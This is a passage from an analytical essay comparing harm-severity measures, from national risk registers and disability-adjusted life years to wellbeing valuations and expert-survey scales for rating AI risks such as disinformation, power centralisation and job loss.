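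Officials can now update the internal assessment behind the register whenever they have better evidence, but the Chronic Risks Analysis is a snapshot. Ministers plan to publish the next one before the end of the current Parliament. A new analysis every few years may be enough for demographic change but is very slow for AI.

### AI in the British documents

The government lists AI as a chronic risk rather than giving it an entry of its own among the 89 risks in the 2025 register. However, it notes that AI has both chronic and acute implications, such as more misinformation or, if the country handles AI badly, a less competitive economy.

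The chapter on AI in the Chronic Risks Analysis covers many of the harms that company frameworks leave out. Officials warn that automation could disrupt industries and reduce income tax revenue, and that AI-enabled disinformation could increase mistrust of government and the media, "especially among those affected by job losses". In that scenario, job losses like those in case C contribute to a political decline like case B. The chapter doesn't estimate how many jobs or how much trust the country might lose, and it treats the extent of job displacement as a long-term uncertainty.

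The register itself treats AI as an influence on other risks. Departments responsible for acute risks must show how chronic risks, including AI, appear in those acute risks and make them worse. The 2026 guide gives the example of cyberattacks, which AI can automate, speed up and make possible for less skilled people. According to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* page, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology keeps a separate AI risk register. It covers risks to security, defence, the economy and society, and includes scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system.

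This arrangement scores AI only through its effect on emergencies. If AI makes a catastrophic cyberattack twice as likely, the likelihood score for that attack may rise. If AI slowly makes voters less able to agree on basic facts, officials may discuss this at length in the Chronic Risks Analysis, but no score will change unless an acute risk becomes more likely or more serious.

### Dutch levels and Swiss prices

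The Dutch and Swiss national risk assessments treat political damage more directly. Dutch analysts begin with a set of national interests that includes social and political stability. They score each kind of damage from A (limited) to E (catastrophic), and damage to the democratic legal order has its own criterion. To score it, they consider whether an event impairs political representation, public administration, the courts, public order or constitutional freedoms, and for how long.

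The Dutch method scores social disruption separately from damage to democracy. One criterion covers daily life, and depends on how many people cannot get to work or school or buy what they need, and for how long. Another covers the social and psychological response, such as fear and anger. A decline like case B, with damage to courts, elections and the press lasting for years, should therefore score near the top of the democratic criterion even if it caused no public outrage or unrest.

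The Swiss method converts every kind of damage into francs. Each indicator has a *marginal cost*, the amount society would pay to avoid one more unit of that damage. One indicator is loss of confidence in the state, which depends on how many people lose confidence, for how long and how deeply. Officials can then add up the results and compare a flood with a political crisis.

A simplified version of the sum shows what this involves. All the figures here, including the prices, are invented. Suppose someone releases a forged recording the day before an election:

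1. Analysts write the scenario. Two million people stop trusting the electoral authority, and their trust returns after a new election 100 days later.
2. They judge the intensity to be 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, because people have serious doubts but still obey the law.
3. They multiply people, days and intensity, which gives 100 million units of lost confidence.
4. At 10 francs a unit, the loss comes to 1 billion francs.
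5. They add the other damage. The new election costs 200 million francs, and two people die in riots, at 5 million francs each. The total is 1.21 billion francs.

Lost confidence makes up more than four fifths of the total, so the result depends mostly on the price of 10 francs a unit. At 1 franc a unit, the total would fall to 310 million francs. No market sets this price, and reasonable people could disagree about it by a factor of ten. At 10 francs a unit, the loss of confidence also counts as much as 200 deaths, which many people would find objectionable.

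Analysts who add up only deaths and repair costs are still making a judgement about lost confidence, because they in effect value it at zero. The Swiss approach has the advantage that a critic can find the value it assigns to lost confidence and argue about it. With the British register, an outsider cannot work out from the printed anchors how much outrage would equal 200 deaths.

### Distress as a multiple of deaths

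The Department of Homeland Security's *Strategic National Risk Assessment 2011* (2015) is the unclassified record of the first US national risk assessment. It compares attacks, accidents and natural disasters by deaths, injuries and illnesses, direct economic loss, people displaced from their homes, psychological distress and environmental damage. The department calculated psychological distress from physical harm. It called the findings provisional because the method had not yet gone through formal review.

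The formula for the number of people in significant distress is:

distress = F × (5 × deaths + injuries and illnesses + ½ × people displaced)

Experts set the factor F between 1.0, for familiar kinds of event, and 1.3, for unfamiliar ones that people dread. If case A involved no injuries or displacement and had the highest factor, its 2,000 deaths would give an estimate of 13,000 distressed people. The assessors used these estimates to sort events into broad bands. For attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, DHS also estimated distress from data on deaths and injuries.

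This is an easy way to include a harm that is hard to observe, and it may work well enough for earthquakes, but it misses distress that has other causes. Cases B and C both score zero because they involve no deaths, injuries or displacement, even if the journalists and judges in case B are frightened and the people in case C are distressed at losing their jobs. The formula gives disasters extra weight for their psychological effects but doesn't add a new kind of harm to the scale.

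### Processes with no start date

A risk assessment can exclude slow harm before anyone scores it. DHS (2015) limited its work on cyberattacks to events with a national impact, which excluded small attacks "which occur on a daily basis", whatever they might add up to over a year. Under the British internal guide, a risk that scores 0 in several categories is unlikely to be serious enough to include. This would count against a purely political harm even if its one high score were a 5. The guide also limits the assessment to single events and gives no score to several risks happening at once.

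Analysts still need a baseline to score a process that passes the filter. For the forged recording, they can compare public confidence after the release with its level the day before. A ten-year decline has no obvious starting date, so analysts have to pick a year, and the harm will look larger if they pick one in which trust was unusually high.

The length of the assessment period matters even more. Suppose that lost confidence in case B rises steadily from 0 to 0.5 over the ten years, among all 50 million citizens. At the invented price of 10 francs, the damage comes to about 456 billion francs. If analysts look only at the first two years, the period over which the British register assesses malicious risks, they count 18 billion francs, or 4% of the total, because most of the harm from a steady decline comes late.

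Analysts also have no obvious point at which to stop counting. If confidence never recovers, each further year they include adds another 91 billion francs to the estimate. For the forged recording, the new election gives them a reason to stop at 100 days.

Scoring likelihood is a smaller problem. The British register's highest likelihood band covers everything above 25%, because officials expect all the risks in the register to be fairly unlikely. A decline that has already begun would therefore get the same likelihood score as an event with a one-in-three chance of happening.

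Some critics of the British method say it treats risks in isolation. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, a review of the method, recommends that officials focus on impact, explore how risks depend on one another and consider a range of scenarios. In the trade press, Professional Security's *UK risk register digest* welcomes the greater detail on new risks but criticises the register for omitting chronic risks and giving limited attention to cascading failures.

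The government has responded to much of this. After COVID-19, officials began to use several scenarios for some risks instead of a single worst case, and the 2026 register includes linked scenarios. The Chronic Risks Analysis covers long-term risks that the register omits, but it does not score them. Ministers defend keeping these risks separate. In October 2025, a member of Parliament asked how the register took account of climate tipping points, where a slow change could suddenly become irreversible. Jarvis (2025), in *Climate Change*, replied for the Cabinet Office that the register focuses on discrete events likely within two to five years, and that officials consider long-term trends that could change the likelihood or impact of those events.

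This is a reasonable answer for an emergency planner, who needs to know how many hospital beds or sandbags to have ready. It works less well for anyone deciding how much a slow harm matters. In case B, officials would record the decline in the courts if it made riots more likely, but not if citizens accepted it peacefully.

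## What health burden measures offer for slow, widespread harm

Public-health statisticians have compared sudden deaths with slow, widespread suffering for more than thirty years. A heart attack can kill someone within hours, while back pain affects hundreds of millions of people but almost never kills. Health ministries must fund work on both from the same budgets, so they need a common unit to compare them.

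### Deaths and illness in one unit

The usual unit is the *disability-adjusted life year*, or DALY, which is one year of healthy life lost to early death or illness. It has two parts:

DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with disability

years of life lost = deaths × standard life expectancy at the age of death

years lived with disability = people living with the condition × disability weight

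The last formula gives the loss for one year. The *disability weight* is a number between 0 (full health) and 1 (a loss equivalent to death), and "disability" covers any loss of health, including a headache. If a woman dies at an age when she could expect to live 40 more years, her death counts as 40 DALYs. If 400 people spend a year with a condition with a weight of 0.1, their combined loss is also 40 DALYs.

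These figures come mainly from the Global Burden of Disease study (GBD), which has thousands of collaborators worldwide. In its latest full results, *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors*, Hay, Ong and colleagues (2025) estimated that the world lost 2.8 billion DALYs in 2023. A little over a third came from living with illness or injury and the rest from early death.

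Low back pain accounted for 70.4 million years lived with disability. Ischaemic heart disease, the largest single cause of lost health, accounted for 193 million DALYs, about 95% of them through early death. The burden of back pain was therefore more than a third that of heart disease, and close to the 90.2 million for diabetes. According to *Global burden of low back pain attributable to smoking*, 619 million people had the condition in 2020, so each lost an average of roughly a ninth of a healthy year per year.

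Depression accounted for 56 million lost years of healthy life. Global Burden of Disease (GBD) researchers count suicides separately, as self-harm, and *Trends in the prevalence and burden of mental disorders*, which uses GBD data, sets the years of life lost to early death from mental disorders at zero. Even so, *The State of Health in Jordan, 1990–2023* ranks depression fifth among all causes of lost health, one place below stroke and five above road injuries.

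A list of deaths would show almost none of this. But the estimates for illness are much less certain than those for death, partly because somebody has to decide how bad each condition is. Hay and colleagues estimate 1.78 to 1.84 billion years of life lost, and 0.76 to 1.28 billion years lived with disability.

### Where the weights come from

*Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (Salomon, Vos and colleagues, 2012) reports surveys conducted for the 2010 round of GBD. The researchers interviewed 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and surveyed another 16,328 online. Each question described two imaginary people in a few plain words, and respondents chose which one was healthier.

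The researchers used probit regression to turn these choices into distances. This works because people disagree most about conditions that are similarly bad. If respondents split evenly between two conditions, the model places both at the same point. If 84% consider the first person healthier, it places the conditions one unit apart, and if 98% do, about two units apart. With enough overlapping pairs, the model can place all 220 conditions in the study on one line.

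This line doesn't show how bad each condition is compared with death, because nobody was asked to compare an illness with dying. One version of the web survey therefore included *population health equivalence* questions, which compared the benefits of different health programmes. If someone thinks that saving 1,000 people from a quick death does as much good as saving 5,000 from lifelong deafness, they implicitly give deafness a weight of 0.2. Salomon and colleagues asked such questions about 30 conditions and used the answers to convert the line to a scale from 0 to 1.

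Acute schizophrenia had the highest weight, 0.76. About a quarter of the conditions had weights below 0.05, and a few, such as mild anaemia and mild hearing loss, were below 0.01. Answers were broadly consistent across countries, but less so in Bangladesh.

The weights are sensitive to wording. *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues, 2015) added surveys of 30,660 people in four European countries and revised some descriptions. The weight for complete hearing loss rose from 0.033 to 0.215 after its description mentioned the psychological effects of social isolation. Adding incontinence to the description of treated spinal injuries below the neck raised their weight from 0.047 to 0.296. Whether a condition lasted a week or a lifetime made almost no difference to how people compared it with others, which gives some support to multiplying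 one weight by any length of time.

The conversion to a scale that includes death is the weakest step. The original web survey recruited people partly through scientific journals and the researchers' own professional networks, so the respondents were not representative of the world's population. The equivalence questions did not appear to produce valid answers in the European surveys, and the researchers went back to the 2010 answers. In *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands*, a Dutch team likewise used GBD's weights as anchors because earlier web surveys had produced poor answers to such questions. Researchers know fairly well which of two illnesses people consider worse, but they know much less about how many cases of a mild illness people would equate with one death.

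### Ten million small losses

Uncertainty about mild conditions matters a great deal when a harm is widespread. Suppose a harm slightly reduces the health of 10 million people for five years. The total loss is 50 million person-years multiplied by the disability weight, compared with an assumed 40 years of life lost for each early death.

| Weight | DALYs lost | Equivalent early deaths |
|---|---|---|
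| 0.05 | 2,500,000 | 62,500 |
| 0.01 | 500,000 | 12,500 |
| 0.004 | 200,000 | 5,000 |
| 0.001 | 50,000 | 1,250 |

On the same assumption, the 2,000 deaths in case A, the attack, amount to 80,000 DALYs. The widespread harm is worse than those deaths if its disability weight exceeds 0.0016, or about 14 hours of healthy life lost per affected person each year.

No survey can measure a weight that precisely. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?*, a 2019 survey of 37,318 people, estimated the weight for mild anaemia at 0.004, with an uncertainty range from 0.001 to 0.009. At 0.001, the widespread harm would be smaller than the attack, and at 0.009 it would be more than five times as large. The Japanese weights also differed from GBD's by more than a factor of two for 55 of the 226 conditions compared.

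An assessor should therefore report a range for such a harm, along with the weight at which its ranking would change. A diffuse harm with a weight around 0.05 would be far worse than the attack on almost any reading of the evidence. At 0.002, the comparison tells us very little. (Some people also object on moral grounds to adding up small losses at all, however accurate the weights are.)

### The disability-rights objection

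Disability weights have drawn criticism since GBD researchers first published a full set in 1996. *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments* reports that ten health experts evaluated 483 conditions for that set. They used the person trade-off method. One form of it required them to choose between prolonging the lives of healthy people and prolonging the lives of a larger number of disabled people.

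Critics found the question offensive because answering it as intended means agreeing that a disabled person's life counts for less. They also argued that much of the disadvantage of disability comes from a person's surroundings. A wheelchair user in a city with ramps and working lifts may lose very little, so a single worldwide weight attributes to the impairment harm that inaccessible buildings cause.

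GBD researchers responded by changing both the question and the people who answered it. Since 2010 they have asked members of the public which of two people is healthier, and they say the weights measure lost health, not wellbeing or a person's worth. The formula for early death also counts the same number of lost years for a disabled person who dies at 40 as for anyone else who dies at that age.

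This answers part of the objection. But if a ministry ranks treatments by healthy years gained, saving a person with a permanent disability can still appear to achieve less than saving someone in full health. The surveys also don't cleanly separate health from surroundings. Deafness received a much higher weight once the description mentioned isolation, which depends partly on whether other people learn to sign.

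Low weights can harm disabled people too. A weight of 0.047 for a spinal injury makes the injury look trivial and gives a health service little reason to spend money on it. Asking people who have the condition may not correct this, because some people adapt to chronic conditions and may then understate what they have lost, as Salomon and colleagues noted in 2012. Anyone who assigns weights to unemployment or life under a corrupt court will have to make the same choice about whom to ask.

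### The attributable share

DALYs measure how much health people have lost, whatever the cause. To estimate how much of that loss is due to smoking or polluted air, GBD researchers compare the actual burden with the burden in a *counterfactual* world where everyone's exposure is at the least harmful level. For smoking, this means that nobody smokes.

The standard measure is the *population attributable fraction*, the health statistician's version of the attributable share. In the simplest case, where people are either exposed or not:

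attributable fraction = p × (RR − 1) ÷ [1 + p × (RR − 1)]

Here p is the proportion of people exposed, and RR, the *relative risk*, is how many times more likely the exposed are to suffer the harm. In an example from *Epidemiology 101*, 27% of people smoke and smokers are 3.2 times as likely to get cancer. Multiplying p by RR − 1 (0.27 × 2.2) gives 0.594, and dividing that by 1.594 gives about 37%. If the relative risk reflects cause and effect, about 37% of the cancers would not have occurred without smoking.

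Hay and colleagues multiply such fractions by the burden of each disease. They attribute 5.8% of all DALYs in 2023, about 160 million, to smoking.

The same arithmetic could apply to case C, the 2 million lost jobs. If 30% of workers are in occupations exposed to AI and they are 1.5 times as likely as others to lose their jobs, the attributable fraction is 13%, or about 260,000 jobs. This could be very different from the figure the Bank of Korea study reported, the number of lost jobs in exposed industries, because some of those jobs would have disappeared anyway.

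The formula is simple to use but even easier to misuse. Vivarium Research's *Population Attributable Fractions* explains that the formula assumes researchers have already established that the exposure causes the harm. *Population attributable fraction*, an article on the BMJ's website, adds that removing the exposure must not change other risks. This second assumption could easily fail for AI, because workers who lose jobs in exposed occupations may compete for jobs elsewhere and so harm the "unexposed" group as well.

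In case B, the democratic decline, there may be no unexposed group. If every voter's news passes through AI systems at some point, researchers cannot compare exposed and unexposed voters. They would have to compare countries or periods, which differ in many other ways.

Choosing the counterfactual is also harder for AI than for tobacco. It could be a world without AI, a world with the AI tools of 2021 (the baseline in OpenAI's "net new" criterion) or a world in which one company withholds one model. The BMJ article describes a measure for partial changes, the *generalised impact fraction*. In the cancer example, halving the share of smokers would prevent about 19% of cancers. The equivalent figure for a single AI company might be close to zero if its customers would switch to a rival, even if AI as a whole did enormous damage.

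Attributable shares can also add up to more than the whole. Hay and colleagues attribute 28.9% of DALYs to behaviour, 18.1% to metabolic risks such as high blood pressure, and 16.0% to environmental and occupational risks. These shares sum to 63%, but the risks together account for only 45.5%, because several can contribute to the same death. Similarly, AI, social media and a reckless political party could each account for half of a fall in trust.

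The GBD's star ratings for evidence would also suit AI risk frameworks well. For many pairs of risk and disease, researchers rate the strength of the evidence from one to five stars, based on a deliberately cautious estimate of the effect. Readers can then distinguish a large effect with weak evidence from a small one with strong evidence, which they couldn't do from a single severity score.

### Prices for wellbeing and for risk

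Losing a job can hurt someone who stays in perfect health. The *wellbeing-adjusted life year*, or WELLBY, covers such losses better than health measures do. One WELLBY is a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year. If ten people each lose half a point for two years, they lose 10 WELLBYs in total.

HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches* recommends a central value of £13,000 per WELLBY, and HACT's *Measuring life satisfaction* gives the range as £10,000 to £16,000. The lower figure is meant to fit the government's existing value for a year of good health, and the upper one comes from research on what people would pay for greater life satisfaction. Parkes, a researcher at the London School of Economics, puts the value at £15,920 in 2024 prices and notes that there has been no equivalent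 measure for children.

Governments usually price deaths using the *value of a statistical life*, which is based on what people will pay to reduce small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $116 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $11.6 million to prevent one expected death. The US transport department's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* used $9.6 million for 2015, and the Institute for Safer Trucking welcomed a later increase to $11.6 million in its *IST Statement on DOT Increase of Value of Statistical Life*. By comparison, the thresholds in California's AI law imply $20 million for each person killed or seriously injured, and those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework imply $100 million.

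How to value lives at different ages is a policy choice, and agencies sometimes reverse it. In February 2026, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission stopped valuing children's lives at twice the adult rate and went back to one value for all ages, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*.

With these prices, an analyst can compare cases A and C. Unemployment generally lowers life satisfaction. If we assume, for illustration, that a year out of work lowers it by half a point for each of the 2 million people, the total loss is 1 million WELLBYs, or £15.9 billion. The lost wages in case C came to about £75 billion on the earlier assumption, but adding the two figures would count some of the harm twice, since people are unhappy partly because they have less money.

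Two methods that governments already use put different values on the 2,000 deaths in case A. If each victim would have lived another 40 years with a life satisfaction of 7, and death counts as 0, the loss is 560,000 WELLBYs, or £8.9 billion. At $11.6 million a death, the loss is $23.2 billion, or roughly £17 billion. The wellbeing loss from unemployment falls between these figures, slightly below the second, so the two methods would rank the cases differently. The first figure also depends on counting death as 0. If people considered a life at 2 out of 10 no better than being dead, the loss would be only 400,000 WELLBYs.

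### Damage that nobody feels yet

Researchers can extend these methods beyond illness. *Quantifying the Impact of Mosquitoes on Quality of Life* asked people in New Jersey whether an average summer day with mosquitoes was better or worse than a day with influenza, a broken wrist or severe hearing loss, all of which have known weights. A similar survey could ask about a month without work, or about living in a town where nobody knows which news to believe.

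Such surveys capture only what people notice. Suppose a government fills its highest court with loyalists, but no citizen loses a case because of it until two years later. Until then, the change may not make anyone ill or less satisfied with life, so the measured harm may be zero in both DALYs and WELLBYs. Yet citizens have already lost the protection of an independent court, even if none of them has needed it yet.

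In GBD's charts, the line for injuries jumps in 1994, largely because of the genocide in Rwanda. The charts do not show the propaganda and the arming of militias that preceded it, and by the time the deaths appeared in the statistics, it was too late to prevent them.

Health statisticians can count damage that people cannot feel. Most people with high blood pressure have no symptoms, so there is little to weigh as a disability. Global Burden of Disease (GBD) researchers therefore treat it as a risk factor and count the strokes and heart disease it causes. Counted this way, high blood pressure accounts for 8.4% of all disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), more than any other specific risk they studied.

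Analysts could treat a weakened court the same way. Suppose a civil conflict would kill 100,000 people, and the decline in case B raises its yearly chance from 0.1% to 0.3%. Over ten years, that adds about 2,000 expected deaths, as many as in case A, even if no conflict breaks out.

The relative risk is hard to estimate. Hay and colleagues drew on more than 3,800 sources for theirs, including trials and studies that followed large groups of people for years. To estimate the risk from losing courts, researchers would have only about 200 countries to study, few of which have lost their courts in comparable circumstances. The result would also include only harm that eventually reaches individuals, which may not be all of what Smuha calls societal harm.

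Adaptation can also hide lasting harm. Citizens who have lived under censorship for ten years may report the same life satisfaction as before, and the WELLBY loss would then disappear even though the censorship continued. GBD researchers partly avoid this problem with illness by asking the general public instead of patients. For censorship, they could ask people in countries with a free press, but they would be asking them to judge a life they had never lived. The answers might also vary more than answers about health. Salomon and colleagues expected judgements about welfare to depend more on social context than judgements about health, which is partly why they avoided asking about welfare.

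London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review* explains that no single headline metric determines value for money under the UK Treasury's current rules for appraising public spending, and that decision makers should also consider effects without a monetary value. An assessor of AI harms could similarly use DALYs for illness, WELLBYs for lost work, and a separate measure for the condition of courts and elections.

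## AI severity scales that already include intangible harms

Measuring each kind of harm separately avoids dubious conversions, but it does not show whether a rigged election is worse than a chemical leak. Some AI researchers have tried to make such comparisons possible by rating deaths, financial losses and political damage on the same severity scale. Their scales cover more kinds of harm than most company policies do, but some harms placed on the same level differ greatly in severity.

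### Sorting harms before grading them

Two of these scales derive from a list of harms from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. In *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, Hoffmann and Frase (2023) based the list on about 100 AI incidents that CSET staff had annotated. They separate *tangible* harm, which a third party can observe and verify, from *intangible* harm, which generally can't be observed directly even if its consequences can. Injury, financial loss and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment are tangible. Harmful content, unequal treatment and violations of privacy, rights or democratic norms are intangible.

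One incident can involve both tangible and intangible harm. The Dutch tax authority used a risk model that wrongly flagged thousands of families for child-benefit fraud. Many fell into debt, which is a tangible harm, and the model flagged immigrant families disproportionately, which is an intangible one. This distinction is separate from the one between discrete and diffuse harm. Diffuse harm can be tangible, such as lost wages spread over a whole country, and a single event, such as the release of a forged video, can do intangible harm.

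Hoffmann and Frase count something as AI harm only if it would not have happened without an AI system's behaviour. They exclude a driverless metro train that hit a wall in Delhi in 2017, because staff had failed to apply its brakes. They include the self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, because its software was slow to recognise a jaywalker as a pedestrian. This yes-or-no test suits crashes, but it cannot record a partial contribution. If AI contributed a tenth of a fall in public trust, for example, assessors would need to estimate that share.

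CSET's annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm than about tangible harm. In one incident, a Scottish football club's automatic camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball, so viewers missed much of the match. Some people would call that a disappointment and others emotional distress. When CSET applied the framework to a public database of incidents, it recorded whether tangible harm had happened or had only been possible, but dropped this distinction for intangible harm because the line was too unclear.

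Hoffmann and Frase left the severity and spread of harm to future work. Their framework can therefore show that an incident harmed democratic norms, but not how badly.

### Grading one incident at a time

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* adds the missing levels. A language model reads reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies on voluntary submissions, and rates the severity of each incident from negligible to catastrophic in 13 categories of harm. Ten categories come from CSET's work, and MIT added psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's knowledge) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. By June 2026 the tracker covered more than 1,400 incidents, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026).

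MIT reports that the model agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. That is good enough for counting injuries, where experts seldom differ, but less reassuring for epistemic or democratic harm, because CSET's annotators often disagreed about intangible harm.

MIT warns that the tracker does not capture diffuse harms that build up across many events, such as labour displacement, because it rates individual incidents. Adding up the ratings would not solve this, because the levels are ranks, not amounts. Suppose a chatbot gives ten million people a slightly slanted account of a court ruling. Each conversation would rate as negligible, if anyone reported it at all, and ten million negligible ratings do not add up to a severe one. Even a count of negligible ratings would mix small harms with none, because that level also includes incidents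 with no reported harm of that type.

### A survey of 272 experts

To score a diffuse harm, assessors need to rate a whole category of risk over a period of years. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to do this for 24 kinds of AI risk. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran monthly from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

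Participants needed at least two years of relevant experience or three substantial publications. Each rated severity only for risks they knew about, so the number of raters varies by risk. The panel included 84 people with expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, 80 in the centralisation of power, 71 in false information and 66 in inequality and unemployment. Almost four fifths of the experts who reported their region came from North America or Europe.

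For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the five years to 2030, once for each of two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments continue what they already do but add no measures specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the second description brief, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

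The severity scale draws on CSET's framework and on earlier work by the researcher Simon Mylius. Five of its ten columns cover bodily harm and damage to infrastructure, property, finances and the environment. The other five cover harmful content, unequal treatment, and harm to rights, democratic norms and privacy.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Toxic or malicious content |
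|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most | Moderately offensive content at most |
| 2, minor | Moderate or severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns | Hate speech or harmful misinformation affecting thousands |
| 3, substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression, weakened institutions | Harassment or incitement to violence affecting thousands |
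| 4, severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Institutions break down, authoritarian takeover | Large coordinated attacks, mass radicalisation |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Democracy collapses globally, or authoritarian rule is locked in | Society breaks down, or truth and trust do so globally |

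MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told experts to use the highest level that applied if a risk could cause several types of harm. This rule prevents averaging from hiding a severe political harm, but it also means that any one of the ten columns can determine the score.

### Similar averages, different chances of catastrophe

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030. Saeri and colleagues also calculated a mean severity for each risk by multiplying each severity level by its probability and adding the results. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives the example of a risk with a 20% chance of level 1, 30% of level 2, 30% of level 3, 15% of level 4 and 5% of level 5. Its mean severity is 2.55.

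The table below lists the five risks with the highest mean severity. The last column shows the average level that experts expected if the harm stopped short of catastrophe. It is calculated from the two published figures as (mean severity − 5 × P) ÷ (1 − P), where P is the chance of catastrophe.

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe | Mean severity otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 3.08 |
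| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 3.09 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 3.19 |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 3.13 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 3.21 |

Experts rated false information almost as severe, on average, as weapons and cyberattacks, but considerably less likely to cause a catastrophe. The averages are close because the experts expected slightly more harm from false information in non-catastrophic cases. They seem to have pictured a fairly steady, middling harm from false information and a wider range of outcomes from weapons and cyberattacks. The size of the gap in the chance of catastrophe is uncertain, since the 95% interval runs from 8.9% to 18.1% for false information and from 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks.

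Mean severity is a poor guide to total harm because it treats every step on the scale as equal. Suppose one risk is certain to reach level 3, while another has an even chance of level 1 or level 5. Both have a mean of 3. If the harm is physical, the first causes at most 99 casualties and the second an expected 500,000 deaths or more. The near-tie in the table therefore does not show that false information and weapons would do similar amounts of damage.

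The inequality and unemployment category did not make the top five, so its mean severity was no higher than 3.44. It stood out in the second scenario, where its chance of catastrophe was still 11% with pragmatic mitigations. The chance was 9% for AI systems pursuing their own goals, the danger that much of the AI safety field was founded to prevent. With the same mitigations, the chance fell from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, from 18% to 11% for power centralisation and from 17% to 7% for competitive dynamics.

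On these figures, the sudden and gradual risks look almost equally dangerous once governments and companies make a modest effort. One expert thought inequality would persist because it is "deeply entrenched in economic and social systems". Another argued that power centralisation reinforces itself, since the companies that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. Saeri and colleagues caution that risks that started higher had more room to fall, and that the study can't separate this effect from a belief that some risks are easier to reduce.

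The absolute percentages are less reliable than the ranking. The experts specialise in AI risk and have no track record as forecasters, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. In earlier forecasting tournaments, estimates of catastrophe from AI by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, though at least one of those tournaments used a threshold of about 800 million deaths instead of 1 million. The risks also overlap, so MIT Sloan warns against combining the 24 percentages into one figure.

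### What the levels treat as equal

The Delphi scale's anchors imply exchange rates between deaths and money, as those in laws and risk registers do. Level 3 starts at one casualty or $1 million, and level 4 at about 100 deaths or $100 million, so both imply $1 million per death. Level 5 starts at 1 million deaths or $100 billion, which implies only $100,000 per death.

These rates are far below the $20 million per casualty in California's AI law or the $11.6 million per death that US transport officials have used. At the officials' rate, a loss of $100 billion equals about 8,600 deaths, yet the scale would put the loss at level 5 and that many deaths at level 4. A risk that mainly costs money can therefore count as catastrophic with far less total harm than a risk that kills people.

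MIT Sloan quotes Neil Thompson, one of the study's leaders, as saying that the nuclear power and aviation industries would not tolerate a 10% chance of catastrophe. The comparison is fair for a million deaths, but less so for a $100 billion loss. That is roughly a thousandth of what the world produces in a year, and the public could barely notice it if it were spread over five years and many countries.

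The study's draft survey set the threshold for catastrophic financial loss at $10 billion, but people testing it pointed out that this was too low, since some damage already exceeded that amount each year. The final threshold is $100 billion, which gives money a tenth of its earlier weight relative to deaths. It also leaves a gap in the scale, because a loss of $50 billion is too large for level 4 and too small for level 5.

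The levels are also wide. Level 4 covers about 100 deaths to a million, so one severe risk could be ten thousand times as deadly as another. This may be unavoidable when experts have so little evidence, but it limits what we can conclude when two risks get the same score.

Political harm raises a different problem because the column for democratic norms contains no numbers, while the columns for privacy and human rights at least refer to how many people are affected. An authoritarian takeover is level 4 whether the country has 400,000 citizens or a billion. Level 4 also includes a $100 million loss, which a large company might suffer from one failed product. Election interference is on the same level as a $10,000 loss.

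Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to the 1 million on the same level, and say that correcting the anchors would require a separate study to build agreement. If they are right, the current anchor undervalues authoritarian rule a hundredfold. The column still ranks political outcomes sensibly, from minor irregularities to global collapse, but it doesn't measure them, so it offers little basis for comparing a takeover with an epidemic.

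### Which harm the experts had in mind

The experts' written comments suggest that many ratings did not concern the harm named in the question. When rating power centralisation, one expert reasoned that large AI companies might drive out start-ups and cost investors between $100 million and $10 billion, which fits level 4. Those losses have little to do with a few companies gaining power over everyone else.

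To assess false information, another expert considered the cost of scams. They set the catastrophic level at $20 billion, apparently by dividing $100 billion over five years, and thought that scams worldwide already cost far more than that. By this reasoning catastrophe is close to certain, but the panel's average estimate of its probability was 12.8%. Other experts may have doubted the cost, attributed less of it to AI, or looked for one enormous loss instead of adding up millions of small ones. The question covered harm "over the next 5 years", which allows experts to add up losses but does not require it, and whether they do so can decide their answer for diffuse harm.

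None of the ten columns covers jobs, so unemployment counts mainly through financial loss. An expert on the panel gave two examples. If 200 graphic designers who earned $50,000 each spend a year out of work, the loss is $10 million, which the scale rates as substantial. If a million software engineers who earned $100,000 each do the same, the loss is $100 billion, which it rates as catastrophic, "even though it is entirely possible in benign or flourishing paths for the future". The job losses in case C would also reach the catastrophic threshold. The scale counts the engineers' lost wages but doesn't subtract the gains from cheaper software, and it leaves out what people lose besides money when they are out of work.

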